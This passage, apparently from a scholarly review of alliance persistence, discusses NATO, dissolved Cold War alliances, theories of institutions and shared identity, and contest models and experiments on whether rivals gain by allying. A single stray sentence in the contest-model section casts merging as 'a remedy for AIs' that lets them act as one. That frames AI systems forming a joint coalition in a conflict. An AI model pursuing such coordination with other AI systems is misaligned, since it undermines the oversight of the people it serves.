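The chapter uses three conditions to explain only three cases, so almost any list of differences between the cases would fit. The United States also never joined the League of Nations, which may have mattered more than how the wartime allies had organised their command. The Concert's regular meetings stopped after seven years while the peace continued, so the 1815 settlement is a weaker success for institutions than the chapter suggests.

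Wallander and Keohane also expected NATO to change gradually from an alliance into a wider institution for managing risks, one that might someday include a democratic Russia. The allies began this change but never gave up their promise of mutual defence, which they needed against Russia after 2014.

### The organisation's own interest in surviving

McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, agrees with Waltz that officials try hard to keep their organisations alive, looking for new tasks when the old ones end. But he argues that this alone cannot explain NATO's survival, because NATO lasts only as long as its members want it. He thinks they wanted it because it was part of a much broader relationship among them, covering many issues and levels of government.

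MWI, a research institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, gives NATO's own officials more credit, calling their part in the alliance's adaptation pivotal but overlooked. The two views are compatible, because officials can draft plans and make it easy for governments to agree but cannot raise taxes or supply soldiers.

Officials can also slow an organisation's adaptation, since even those who want it to survive may not recognise what survival requires. According to Wallander, many soldiers and politicians in NATO countries were at first unwilling to give up the forces and plans they had built for collective defence. NATO's military headquarters hesitated to share its procedures with former enemies after keeping them secret from those countries for forty years. Member countries' armed forces came to support the new tasks only after trying them.

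### Three alliances that had institutions and ended

Some alliances had institutions and still ended, which needs explaining if institutions preserve alliances. The most prominent Cold War examples were the Warsaw Pact, the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) and the Central Treaty Organization (CENTO), which linked Britain with Turkey, Iran and Pakistan.

| Alliance | Institutions | Had the threat receded? | End |
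|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact, 1955 | Joint command, regular exercises, largely standard weapons | Yes | 1991 |
| SEATO, 1954 | Headquarters and yearly exercises, but no joint command | Not clearly | 1977 |
| CENTO, 1955 | Headquarters, exercises and economic projects, but no joint command | No | 1979 |

The Warsaw Pact is the most difficult of the three for Wallander's theory. Its armies used mostly Soviet-designed weapons, which made their equipment more uniform than NATO's, and they had trained together for decades. By her definition, many of these assets were general. The Pact's one large joint operation was against a member, Czechoslovakia, in 1968.

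But the Soviet Union had imposed these institutions. The supreme commander was always a Soviet officer, and the new governments of eastern Europe saw the Pact as a means of controlling them. In June 1990 its members agreed to turn it into an alliance of equals. Within nine months they had agreed to dissolve its military structures instead, and they ended the Pact on 1 July 1991. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia then spent years adapting their armies to NATO's standards. They were willing to pay heavily to replace an alliance they had never freely chosen.

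Their choice suggests that a joint command is valuable only to governments that want to act together, a condition missing from the argument about general assets. The same headquarters can make it easier for willing members to cooperate and for a leader to dominate them, as the Athenian fleet did.

SEATO had only a small headquarters and no forces of its own. Pakistan left after the war of 1971, in which its partners had not fought for it, and France stopped taking part in 1974. The remaining members closed the organisation in 1977, two years after communist victories in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Some of them were on better terms with China by then, but the danger SEATO was meant to counter had not simply gone away. The treaty behind SEATO stayed in force, and the United States still treats it as a basis of its commitment to defend Thailand. Closing the organisation while keeping the treaty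 fits the argument from costs, since such a small institution saved its members little.

Iraq, a founding member of CENTO, left in 1959 after its monarchy was overthrown. Iran left in 1979 after its own monarchy fell, Pakistan and Turkey followed, and the organisation closed that year. That December, the Soviet Union, which CENTO was meant to contain, invaded Afghanistan.

CENTO did have assets with other uses. It had helped to build a railway between Turkey and Iran and a telecommunications link connecting both countries to Pakistan. But both kept working without the alliance, so they gave members no reason to keep it. An asset with many uses holds an alliance together only if members would lose it by leaving, as they would with NATO's joint command.

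SEATO and CENTO are therefore weak evidence of what happens once a common threat has gone. They show, however, that a secretariat and regular exercises cannot save an alliance from revolutions or from disagreement about whom it is meant to serve. Of the three dissolved alliances, only the Warsaw Pact had both extensive institutions and a receding threat, and it differed from NATO in too many other ways for a comparison to show what institutions contribute.

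*Alliances as Institutions* (Rafferty 2000) compares NATO, the Warsaw Pact, SEATO and the alliance of Australia, New Zealand and the United States. It argues that institutions preserve an alliance by making it work better and by creating norms that give members a kind of loyalty to it. If an alliance performs well, it takes on new tasks when its norms are strong and otherwise continues unchanged. If it performs badly, its members cut back its tasks to save it when the norms are strong and otherwise dissolve it.

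Rafferty also finds that when an alliance has institutions and norms, its members try to repair it before leaving. SEATO's slow decline fits this pattern, as does the brief attempt to reform the Warsaw Pact. Her theory handles imposed institutions better than Wallander's does, because a joint command can exist without any loyalty to it. But loyalty is hard to measure separately from the decision to stay, so the theory risks explaining an alliance's survival by loyalty inferred from that survival.

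### Do institutions make allies more reliable?

An alliance can last for a long time and still fail when its members need it. In *Alliance Institutionalization and Alliance Performance*, Leeds and Anac (2005) tested whether institutions make allies more likely to keep their promises in war. For alliances formed between 1815 and 1989, they measured how formal each one was and how much peacetime military coordination it required. To their surprise, they found no evidence that greater formality or coordination made an alliance more reliable. This agrees with Leeds and Savun's finding that close peacetime coordination was associated with more violations.

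The result weakens the idea that joint planning binds governments to fight. A joint headquarters can make an allied army more effective if governments send it, without making them any more likely to send it. But the result does not prove that institutions are useless. As with the earlier statistics, governments may build strong institutions because they doubt their partners, and alliances that deter every attack are never tested.

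Davis also questions whether institutions make alliances last. The longest-lasting coalitions in his study did build more institutions and take on wider tasks, but mostly after victory. The Concert's regular meetings began after Napoleon was defeated, and the Locarno treaties came seven years after Germany's defeat. Allies who already wanted to cooperate may have created the institutions, in which case the institutions are a sign of cohesion rather than its cause.

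Wallander and Keohane's account of the coalition after 1812 partly answers whether institutions keep alliances alive, because the coalition's ministers were already managing disputes among themselves during the war. But those contacts did not prevent the crisis over Poland and Saxony, and the formal system of meetings came later.

The objection is weaker for NATO, as Davis recognises. Its members built its main institutions about forty years before the Soviet Union broke up, and they did so partly out of fear, not just because they trusted one another. The Korean War frightened them into creating an integrated military staff, which NATO had lacked, and many of its internal rules came from fear of Germany.

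The allies' shared interests and similar governments could still have produced both strong institutions and a lasting alliance. To separate these causes, researchers would need to study institutions that did not arise from governments already getting along. The Warsaw Pact comes closest, since Soviet power created its institutions, and they did not hold the members together once that power was gone. The test is imperfect because members may dislike an institution they were forced to join. But it suggests that institutions are much better at helping willing allies stay together than at keeping unwilling ones from leaving.

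## Can shared identity hold allies together without an enemy?

Some scholars think allies stay together willingly because they see one another as members of the same group. Such an alliance would not need a common enemy to last.

### Peace without an alliance

The idea of a security community goes back to the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who studied the North Atlantic countries with seven colleagues in 1957. They defined it as a group of people with a "real assurance" that its members "will not fight each other physically" and will settle their disputes in some other way. Adler and Barnett revived the concept in *Security Communities* (1998) after decades of neglect.

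Deutsch used the term "amalgamated security community" for formerly independent states that merge under one government, as the American states did. In a pluralistic security community, states keep separate governments, as Norway and Sweden have since they ended their union in 1905 without fighting. War between them has since become hard to imagine. An essay on E-International Relations quotes Deutsch's view that pluralistic communities are "somewhat easier to attain and easier to preserve". One possible reason is that people who share a government can fight over who controls it or who may leave, as Americans did in 1861.

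Members of a security community, unlike allies, do not have to promise one another military help. In 1948 and early 1949 Sweden, Norway and Denmark tried to form a Scandinavian defence union. They had similar societies, no fear of one another and a powerful Soviet neighbour, but the talks failed because Norway wanted a link to American power and Sweden wanted to stay neutral. Shared identity may therefore be a better explanation of why former allies don't fight each other than of why they remain allies.

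### From contact to trust

Adler and Barnett describe three stages in the growth of a security community. In the first, states find a reason to work together, such as a common threat, new technology or the prospect of trade. At this point a future community may look exactly like an ordinary alliance.

People then trade, travel and meet in joint organisations more often, and officials learn how their counterparts think. Powerful states speed this up, because weaker ones hope to share their security and prosperity.

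In the third stage the members come to trust one another and develop a shared identity. Adler and Barnett describe trust as believing despite uncertainty. Governments that don't yet trust each other rely on organisations to check that everyone keeps their promises. Later they rely on what they believe about one another. A shared identity can form only once there is some trust, but it then deepens that trust. For example, France had its own nuclear weapons when it left NATO's military command in the 1960s, but its allies did not see them as a threat, whereas the same governments have worried a great deal about a possible Iranian bomb.

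Deutsch measured community by counting transactions such as trade and migration. Adler and Barnett object that these counts do not show what people thought of one another, since contact can also create enemies. They suggest looking at whether states fortify their borders against each other, how leaders talk about the group, and whether military planners treat other members as possible enemies. War plans are probably the best evidence, because a government that leaves a neighbour out of its worst-case plans will suffer badly if it is wrong, while leaders risk little by talking of common values.

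This account is hard to refute because it allows communities to start in many ways and each cause to strengthen the others. Adler and Barnett themselves describe it as a framework for research, not a full theory.

### Why democracies might trust one another

In 1996 the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen used similar ideas to explain NATO. He argued that governments judge how a foreign state will behave abroad partly by how it treats its own people. Democracies settle disputes at home by voting and compromise, so their leaders can point to this record when they tell another democracy that they want peace, while a ruler who jails opponents has no such record. Through repeated dealings, democracies learn to see each other as "us" and autocracies as possible enemies.

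This helps to explain why Britain and France wanted American forces to stay in Europe after 1945. The United States was by far the strongest state in the world, so if states balance against power alone, western Europe should have leaned towards the Soviet Union. Risse-Kappen adds that the American government had not yet decided to treat the Soviet Union as an enemy. Roosevelt, and at first Truman, hoped to keep working with Stalin. American policy hardened as the Soviet Union suppressed its political opponents in eastern Europe.

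Walt's balance-of-threat theory explains much of the same history, since the Soviet army was close by and had just occupied half the continent. But if people judge a state's intentions by its form of government, Risse-Kappen's theory explains why some states seem threatening, and adds to Walt's theory without replacing it.

NATO's early membership fits the identity account only partly. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance in 1949, but it owned the Azores, where the Americans wanted air bases. Spain, also a dictatorship, could not join until it became a democracy, although it had accepted American bases in 1953. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, Greece left the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, to avoid expulsion, but it stayed in NATO. Western governments cared whether their partners were democracies, but they made exceptions when they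 needed an ally's territory.

### The hidden strengths of democratic alliances

In *Why NATO Endures*, Thies (2009) argues that NATO is a different kind of alliance from almost all those before 1939. Earlier allies were often rivals for dominance in Europe, so they plotted against one another and left when they found a better deal. NATO's members encourage one another to grow stronger because they do not expect to become enemies.

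Thies also thinks democracies are good at repairing quarrels. Elections regularly replace leaders who have fallen out, and a government that dislikes an ally's policy can wait for that ally's next election. Leaders who want re-election need successes to show voters, and none wants the blame for wrecking NATO. Thies notes that observers have announced a crisis in NATO in almost every year of its history, usually without defining the term, and that most of these disputes soon faded.

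But democracies have also let alliances lapse. Britain, France and the United States were all democracies when their wartime partnership ended after 1918. The United States and New Zealand were both democracies when they fell out over nuclear-armed ships in the 1980s, while the Soviet Union was still a threat. The former partners did not expect to fight each other in either case, which supports Deutsch's idea of a security community more than Thies's claim about lasting alliances. Elections can also bring in a leader who values the alliance less than the last one did.

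Leeds and Savun's finding that democracies violate fewer alliances supports Thies. But in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) warn that an alliance can last even if its members are unreliable. In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman account for how states develop and find that democracies are then no more reliable than other allies.

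### Does "us" need a "them"?

A shared identity may depend on an outsider. In Risse-Kappen's account, democracies define themselves partly by contrast with autocracies, and Adler and Barnett expect a community to define itself in relation to other groups. If the enemy supplied that contrast, its defeat could weaken the identity along with the alliance.

The outsider that allies define themselves against can be something other than a state. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver has argued that western Europeans define themselves against their own violent past. The outsider could also be autocracy in general, in which case NATO still had one after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. But counting autocracy as the outsider makes the theory hard to test, because there is always an autocracy somewhere.

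Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) devised a test of part of this question in *Fading Friendships*. They argue that a shared trait draws states together when few others have it, and does so less as it becomes common. Suppose a democracy in a world of 20 states is equally likely to quarrel with any of the other 19. If there are four democracies, 16 of its possible opponents are autocracies, so an alliance of all the democracies could help it in 84 percent of its quarrels. If there are 16 democracies, that figure falls to 21 percent. Most of its possible opponents would then be fellow democracies, so it would do better to choose allies by another trait, such as region or religion.

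Gartzke and Weisiger first built a computer simulation in which states with different preferences and capabilities propose, accept or reject alliances. An alliance acts on a compromise between its members' preferences, so each state gains strength but gives up some control over policy. In an online appendix, *Results from Alternate Specifications of the Agent-Based Model*, they varied five settings, including the number of states and the threshold for counting as a democracy, and got largely the same results. However, the simulated states do not consider that an ally they accept today could later veto a better offer.

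The researchers then used standard data on alliances and governments to examine which pairs of real states were allied, and the historical pattern matched their argument. Democracies strongly preferred one another as allies when they were scarce, and this preference weakened as democracy spread. Pairs of democracies became more likely to be allied over time, but democracy became a weaker predictor of which states would ally.

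This is good evidence that the political importance of a shared identity can change even when the identity itself does not, but weaker evidence that shared identity can hold allies together only when they have an enemy. Democracy spread rapidly as the Soviet Union weakened and collapsed, so the loss of a common threat could have produced some of the same pattern. The researchers took account of pairs' past conflicts, but they describe this as an imperfect measure of common threat. They also studied which states were allied, not why existing alliances ended. One decision about a large alliance can also affect many pairs at once, such as the 171 pairs among NATO's 19 members in 1999.

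Democracy has lost ground in many countries since 2012, so the theory implies that the remaining democracies should be moving closer together. The Atlantic Council's *Why democracies stick together* (2025) reports that the more democratic and prosperous a country is, the less likely it is to ally with a non-democratic power. That fits the theory, but comparing countries does not show whether the attraction has grown over time. The American quarrels with Europe in 2025 and 2026 suggest that it has not grown everywhere.

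### Suez and Iraq

States that share an enemy and an identity usually behave alike, so the most useful cases are those in which their interests diverged. In 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France planned an invasion with Israel and kept it secret from the United States. When they attacked, President Eisenhower opposed them at the United Nations and withheld financial help from Britain, whose currency was under pressure, until it agreed to withdraw.

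Risse-Kappen expects democratic allies to consult one another and to avoid using economic or military power as leverage. At Suez, the British and French broke these rules by not consulting the Americans, who then broke them by using economic pressure to make their allies withdraw. He allows for such breaches, but expects governments to offer excuses or make amends. In 1958 the United States resumed the nuclear cooperation with Britain that Congress had ended in 1946. This looks like an attempt to make amends, but the Americans also had a military reason to work with Britain, because the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite a few months earlier. France concluded that it could not rely on the United States and sought greater independence.

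As Deutsch would expect, none of the three allies prepared for war with another. But Suez is weak evidence about whether identity can replace an enemy, because the allies still faced one. That same week, Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary, and the Soviet government was hinting at rocket attacks on Britain and France.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a better test because the Soviet Union no longer existed. France and Germany opposed the war and, with Belgium, delayed NATO's preparations to defend Turkey. Britain, Spain, Italy and Poland supported the United States. All of these countries were democracies, so their shared form of government did not determine which side they took.

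Shared identity may have limited how far the allies took the quarrel. Germany let American forces use its airspace and bases, and German soldiers guarded some of the bases. French and German troops also served in NATO's force in Afghanistan. New leaders in Germany in 2005 and France in 2007 then improved relations with Washington, much as Thies would predict. But Spain's 2004 election brought in a government that withdrew Spanish troops from Iraq. Europe's dependence on American protection could also explain why the allies limited the dispute.

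### Alliances between unlike governments

The wartime alliance of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union seems to support the identity account. After Germany's defeat, the two democracies stayed close and both fell out with the Soviet Union. Davis's view that victors split over the principles of the peace also supports this account, because similar governments are more likely to agree on those principles. But the quarrel with the Soviet Union soon gave Britain and the United States a new common enemy. Before that, they had begun to drift apart. The Americans abruptly ended their wartime aid to Britain in August 1945 and stopped sharing nuclear secrets a year later.

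Countries with different kinds of government can also stay allied for a very long time. In 1943 Britain used its medieval alliance with Portugal, by then a dictatorship, to obtain bases in the Azores.

Similarity does not always prevent war either. The Soviet Union and China were both communist when their troops fought on their border in 1969, as were China and Vietnam when they went to war ten years later. Risse-Kappen would reply that autocrats' values give them no reason to trust one another. Adler and Barnett are more open to communities of non-democracies, and suggest that the states of Southeast Asia might build one around economic development. But Thailand and Cambodia, which both belong to ASEAN, the region's main organisation, fought across their border in 2025.

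### Evidence that would favour identity

Most of what NATO's members have done since 1991 fits more than one explanation. The table shows three situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour.

| Situation | If threat matters most | If institutions matter most | If identity matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member becomes a dictatorship but the enemy stays the same | Allies keep it while it is useful | Allies keep working with it through the usual procedures | Allies start to distrust it and plan without it |
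| A democratic member builds a large army after the enemy has gone | Neighbours may grow wary | Neighbours stay calm if the army is under joint command | Neighbours stay calm whoever commands it |
| The enemy has gone and the formal alliance has stopped working | Costly help ends | Costly help ends | Costly help continues |

Greece remained in NATO after the 1967 coup brought a military dictatorship to power, which counts against the view that shared identity holds allies together, at least while the Soviet threat was strong. Germany has been rearming since 2022 without alarming most of its neighbours, but this does not show whether shared identity alone would keep them from feeling threatened, because Russia is again a common threat and German forces serve within NATO.

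New Zealand offers an imperfect test of whether shared identity can hold allies together without an enemy. The United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand in 1986, and the Soviet Union broke up five years later. New Zealand still sent special forces to fight alongside the Americans in Afghanistan in 2001. This supports the idea that shared identity can sustain cooperation, although New Zealand may also have feared terrorism or hoped to repair its relations with Washington.

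The dispute over Greenland raises the opposite possibility, that an alliance could outlast the security community among its members. Denmark and the United States are both democracies and remain formal allies, and President Trump now says he will not use force. But if Danish military planners keep preparing for an American attack, the two countries will no longer meet Deutsch's definition of a security community, even if both stay in NATO.

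## Does it pay to ally with someone you expect to fight later?

Unlike states that trust each other, the Balkan allies expected to quarrel once their enemy had gone, and the partition treaty that two of them signed did not prevent a war. Economists have asked whether it makes sense to join such an alliance. They mostly use simple models in which rivals spend effort to win a prize, and some have paid volunteers to play the same games. In these models, "allies" are players who pool their strength against a third player, with or without a treaty.

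### How a contest works

A contest success function is a formula that turns the effort of rival sides into each side's chance of winning. In the most common version, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a side's chance is its share of all the effort spent:

*p = x / (x + y)*

Here *x* is the side's own effort and *y* is everyone else's. Effort can mean soldiers, money or anything else used up in fighting, and the loser does not get it back. A side that supplies 30 of 100 units wins 30 percent of the time. Each extra unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning, but by less than the one before.

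Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each unit of effort costs 1. A player then expects to gain *x/(x + y) − x*. It should keep adding effort until the last unit raises its expected winnings by exactly what that unit costs, which happens when

*y / (x + y)² = 1*

### Three equal rivals

If three equal rivals all fight one another, each faces two others who spend as much as it does, so *y* is 2*x*. The condition becomes 2*x*/(3*x*)² = 1, which gives an effort of 2/9. Each wins a third of the time, so its expected payoff is 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9, or 0.111. Together they spend two thirds of the prize's value.

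Suppose two of them ally against the third and will fight each other if they win. They have to reason backwards from that last fight. With two equal players, *y* equals *x*, so each spends 1/4 and expects a net gain of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Beating the outsider is therefore worth only 1/4 to each ally, while the outsider would gain the full 1 by winning.

Let *X* be the allies' combined effort and *z* the outsider's. Each ally adds effort until (1/4) × *z*/(*X* + *z*)² = 1, and the outsider until *X*/(*X* + *z*)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if *X* is a quarter of *z*, which gives *X* = 1/25 and *z* = 4/25. The allies win one time in five. Each contributes half of the joint effort, so each expects 1/5 × 1/4 − 1/50 = 0.03, about a quarter of what it would expect without the alliance.

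If somebody could force the allies to split the prize equally, victory would be worth 1/2 to each. The same steps give *X* = 1/9 and *z* = 2/9. The allies win a third of the time, and each expects 1/3 × 1/2 − 1/18 = 1/9. That is no better than standing alone, because the allies free-ride. Each bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only half the benefit, so both hold back.

The allies come out ahead only if they also choose their effort as a single player would. The war is then a contest between two equal sides. Each side spends 1/4 and expects a net gain of 1/4, which the allies split equally for 0.125 each.

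| Arrangement | Effort of the pair | Effort of the third rival | Chance that one of the pair wins | Each of the pair expects | The third rival expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 0.444 | 0.222 | 67% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Allies who fight after winning | 0.040 | 0.160 | 20% | 0.030 | 0.640 |
| Enforced equal split, separate efforts | 0.111 | 0.222 | 33% | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| Enforced equal split, acting as one | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.250 |

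The later fight hurts the allies far more than free-riding does. If they coordinated perfectly during the war but still fought afterwards, each would expect about 0.028, slightly less than the 0.03 they expect with free-riding, because their extra effort would provoke more effort from the outsider. As a remedy for AIs, merging is attractive mainly because it lets them act as one, but in this example it improves on standing alone by only an eighth.

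### The puzzle of why alliances form

Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, studied the same problem with players of different strengths. The title contrasts Ronald Coase's idea that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient agreement with Mancur Olson's idea that members of a group free-ride on one another. In their model, each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, which should favour allies who share the work. But three equal players each expect a payoff of 0.222 when they all fight one another, while two who ally and fight each other later expect only 0.151 each.

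They then compared the results across different distributions of strength. In some cases one player would have liked an alliance, but they found none in which both partners would. The player left outside the alliance always gained from it.

In a second version of the model, two equally strong players each got some satisfaction from the other's victory. They still did better without an alliance unless their aims were identical, in which case allying made no difference. Shared values may make allies less likely to fight, but in this model they do not make an alliance worthwhile if the allies will still fight later.

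Economists call this the paradox of alliance formation because real alliances are common. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, traces it to the two causes in the example. Allies have to share or fight over what they win, and they free-ride on each other while trying to win it. Bloch adds that an alliance of everyone is a special case. If all three rivals share the prize peacefully, nobody spends anything on fighting and each gets 1/3, three times what it expects from a war. One explanation for why everybody doesn't make peace is that two rivals who cannot trust each other to share a prize are unlikely to trust a third.

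The paradox depends heavily on the assumption in these models that, without an alliance, the two players immediately fight each other as well as the third player. In 1941, Britain and the Soviet Union were both at war with Germany, but neither would have attacked the other if they had failed to agree. A war of all against all is the wrong comparison when rivals can put off their own quarrel without an alliance.

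Enemies usually try to split an alliance whose members are likely to fall out later, and the coalition against Napoleon guarded against this. But the models also imply that the enemy should welcome such an alliance. The simplest models therefore probably leave out much of what allies gain, including the chance that an alliance will deter the enemy from fighting.

### When the armies already exist

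*On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas 1998) models three players who each have a fixed amount of strength. They don't choose how much effort to put in, so allies cannot free-ride, and a second fight uses up none of their strength. Two players ally if and only if strength has increasing returns, meaning that doubling a side's strength more than doubles its odds of winning.

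The formula for each side's chance of winning raises the sides' strengths to a power before comparing them. Suppose all three players have a strength of 1. With a power of 1, two allies beat the outsider 2/3 of the time and then have an even chance against each other, so each wins the prize 1/3 of the time, the same as it would alone. With a power of 2, the allies' combined strength of 2 counts as 4 against the outsider's 1. They beat the outsider 4/5 of the time, and each ally's chance of the prize rises from 1/3 to 2/5.

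Skaperdas also found that the two weaker players tend to ally against the strongest. Suppose the strengths are 3, 2 and 2, again with a power of 2. A weak player wins the prize 24 percent of the time alone, 27 percent in alliance with the strong player and 32 percent in alliance with the other weak player. The strong player would help it win the first war but would probably beat it in the second. Waltz expected this kind of balancing, and Skaperdas gives a reason for it that does not depend on trust.

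Real wars fall between the two kinds of model. States usually enter a war with armies they have already built, as Skaperdas assumes, but fighting uses up soldiers and money that the victors would need to fight each other. An alliance between states that expect to fight each other later looks best when one short campaign will beat their common enemy and leave the allies' forces largely intact.

### Other ways round the puzzle

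Limits on what players can spend may also make an alliance worthwhile. Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, found that intermediate budgets can overcome the disadvantages of allying in a contest that the highest spender always wins. A player with a modest budget has little hope against a richer one, but two such players may be able to outspend the richer player together. Their budgets also limit how much they can waste on fighting each other afterwards.

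Allies may gain if each supplies something the other lacks, such as a navy and an army. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) assumes that allies' contributions are worth more combined than separately, and that anyone may join any alliance. When this advantage is moderate, two competing alliances can form, and everyone does better than in a war of all against all, even though the winners still fight each other. When the advantage is too small, members leave, and when it is too large, everyone joins the same alliance and only the fight among its members remains.

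With only three rivals, the advantage from combining efforts has to be very large. In the earlier example, the allies would gain only if their combined effort counted for more than about five times the sum of their separate efforts. Above eight times, the outsider would do better to join them, which would bring back the three-way fight.

*Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* (Garfinkel, 2004) found that alliances can benefit their members without such an advantage, even though the winners fight over their gains. When everyone belongs to an alliance, everyone free-rides, so the main war becomes less destructive. If four equal rivals form two pairs, the same formula as before gives each player an expected payoff of 0.094, compared with 0.0625 if all four fight separately.

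A player who looks far enough ahead stays in the alliance, even though leaving would bring a short-term gain. If one pair broke up, its two former members would at first each expect 0.25, because victory would be worth too little to the remaining pair for it to fight hard. But the remaining pair would then break up too, and all four players would be back at 0.0625. Garfinkel found at least one stable arrangement of this kind when there are enough players. This result explains rival blocs better than it explains an alliance against a single common enemy, because the gain comes from both sides fighting less.

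Allies can also help each other without pooling anything they will later have to divide. Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026), in *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, studied two players who fight the same enemy on separate fronts and each keep what they win. In their main example, the fronts are worth 12 and 10, the players' budgets are 0.4 and 1.2, and the enemy's budget is 1. By their formulas, the weaker player can expect to win about 3.2 and the stronger about 9.0.

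If the stronger player gives 0.2 of its budget to the weaker one, these figures rise to 4.2 and 9.2. The giver gains because the enemy moves forces to the reinforced front, which cuts the share it sends against the giver from 24 to 15 percent. The players don't need to know the enemy's exact strength. In this example, some transfer is guaranteed to help both players if their estimate of that strength could be wrong by up to 20 percent, but no transfer is guaranteed to help both if it could be wrong by 40 percent. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) examines a variant in which one player leaves some of the contested territories to its partner.

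Neither version includes a fight between the allies after victory, so both suit cases where each ally's army will end the war holding the land that ally is supposed to keep.

### Can fear of an ally be useful?

Some distrust may make an alliance stronger. Niou and Zeigler (2019), in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, modelled three players who divide their resources between weapons and production. The winners take whatever the losers have not spent on weapons, and allies split it in proportion to their contributions. But the alliance may collapse into a war of all against all. Because each ally's weapons also protect it from its partner, the risk of collapse makes both allies arm more and free-ride less.

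The table shows what their formulas give when the three players are equally strong and their combined resources are worth 1.

| Chance that the alliance collapses | Chance that one of the allies wins | Each ally expects | The outsider expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 0.123 | 0.309 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 56% | 0.123 | 0.198 |
| 100% (no real alliance) | 67% | 0.111 | 0.111 |

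Equal allies prefer an alliance with some risk of collapse, as long as that risk is below one half, to an alliance with none. Niou and Zeigler conclude that states may reasonably choose a risky partner over a safe one. But even the best level of risk raises an ally's expected gain by only about 1 percent, so a small advantage of any other kind would outweigh it. More importantly, allying is better than standing alone at every level of risk short of certain collapse.

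Niou and Zeigler's result is nearly the opposite of Esteban and Sákovics's, mainly because their models treat weapons differently. In Esteban and Sákovics's model, the victors have to arm from scratch for a second war. In Niou and Zeigler's, the allies would use the weapons they bought for the alliance against each other, and the alliance collapses while the enemy is still fighting. Niou and Zeigler's result therefore has little bearing on allies who stay together until victory and then have to rearm.

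Distrust also affects stronger and weaker allies differently. In one example, two allies hold 46 and 29 percent of all resources and have an even chance of falling out. The weaker ally puts 45 percent of its resources into weapons, and the stronger puts in 35 percent. The weaker ally has more to fear from a collapse, so the stronger one can leave more of the arming to it.

Evidence from civil wars suggests that groups often ally with likely enemies. Niou and Zeigler cite a 2016 study by Zeigler, which found that about 75 percent of rebel alliances joined groups that had fought each other before or held opposing ideologies. Such alliances also made the civil war more likely to start again. These findings do not show that the allies' distrust of each other made them fight the government harder.

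### Divisions that both sides prefer to war

The victors in the three-rival example would lose half the prize's value by fighting each other. Fighting is worth a quarter of the prize to each, so any division that gives each of them more than a quarter leaves both better off than fighting. Economists and political scientists call the set of such divisions the bargaining range.

More generally, suppose the first victor would win a war against the second with probability *p*, and fighting would bring them losses of *a* and *b* respectively. The first should accept any share above *p − a*, and the second should accept any division that leaves the first with less than *p + b*. The range acceptable to both has width *a + b*, so the more destructive a war would be, the more divisions could prevent it. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review, reports a related result by Jackson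 and Nei that, in their model, no network of alliances is both stable and free of war unless trade gives countries more to lose by attacking a partner.

If such a range always exists, the victors should never fight. They may still fight because each is unsure how strong or determined the other is, or because they cannot rely on each other's promises. A victor may also prefer one war now to guarding against a rival for ever. In that case, caring more about the future makes war more likely, since the winner would enjoy the benefits long afterwards.

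A shift in power can undo a bargain even when both sides are fully informed. Suppose two victors are equally strong and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. Both should prefer peace if the first gets between 40 and 60 percent. If the first victor's chance of winning later rises to 80 percent, that range moves to between 70 and 90 percent, and no division lies in both ranges. The first victor will then reopen any earlier bargain, which is the commitment problem in Fearon's model. Because holding a strategic province can itself shift power, victors should find it easier to divide money.

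### What volunteers did

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, had 240 students in Munich play the three-rival contest for money. A computer assigned each student a permanent role, either as one of two allies or as the lone opponent, and matched them with different people over 12 rounds. The prize was 450 tokens, and each side's chance of winning it equalled its share of the total effort.

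In one version, the winning allies split a prize of 450 tokens equally. Another doubled the prize to 900 tokens to check that the players responded to money, and they did. In a third, the winning allies had to fight each other for the whole prize. In the last, two strangers fought each other for the same 450 tokens, with no war against an outsider. The table gives approximate averages from the second half of the rounds.

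| Effort, in tokens | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two allies against the opponent, equal split to follow | 50 | 148 |
| Two allies against the opponent, fight to follow | 18 | 134 |
| Each former ally in the later fight | 112.5 | 171 |
| Each stranger in the same fight | 112.5 | 180 |

The allies spent far more against their opponent than the theory predicts. It also predicts that the prospect of a later fight would cut their effort by nearly two thirds, but that prospect made no statistically significant difference. People in such experiments usually spend too much, perhaps because they enjoy winning. Ke and colleagues also suggest that allies may have fought hard in the first contest to intimidate their partners before the second.

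Former allies fought each other about as hard as strangers did. Only 24 students played the version with strangers, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect of comradeship. Among former allies, 37.5 percent said they had tried to keep effort low for the benefit of both, compared with 16.7 percent of strangers.

The averages imply that an ally gained roughly 40 tokens a round when the allies shared the prize and lost roughly 40 when they then had to fight each other. So the students' willingness to fight hard for an alliance that would end in such a fight is not evidence that it was worth joining.

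Real allies may free-ride more than the students did. *Structural balance in complex networks* describes a model of the Second Congo War in which groups fight less hard when their allies are stronger. That model reproduced the observed pattern of violence fairly well.

### Unequal shares and broken promises

In the first experiment, the winning allies could not choose whether to fight each other. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) gave them that choice in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, the working paper for a study published in 2015. The 282 participants played 24 rounds. After a victory, each ally voted either to accept a fixed division of the prize or to fight for all of it, and a single vote to fight started a fight 90 percent of the time.

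| Version | Allies who voted to fight | Winning alliances that fought |
|---|---|---|
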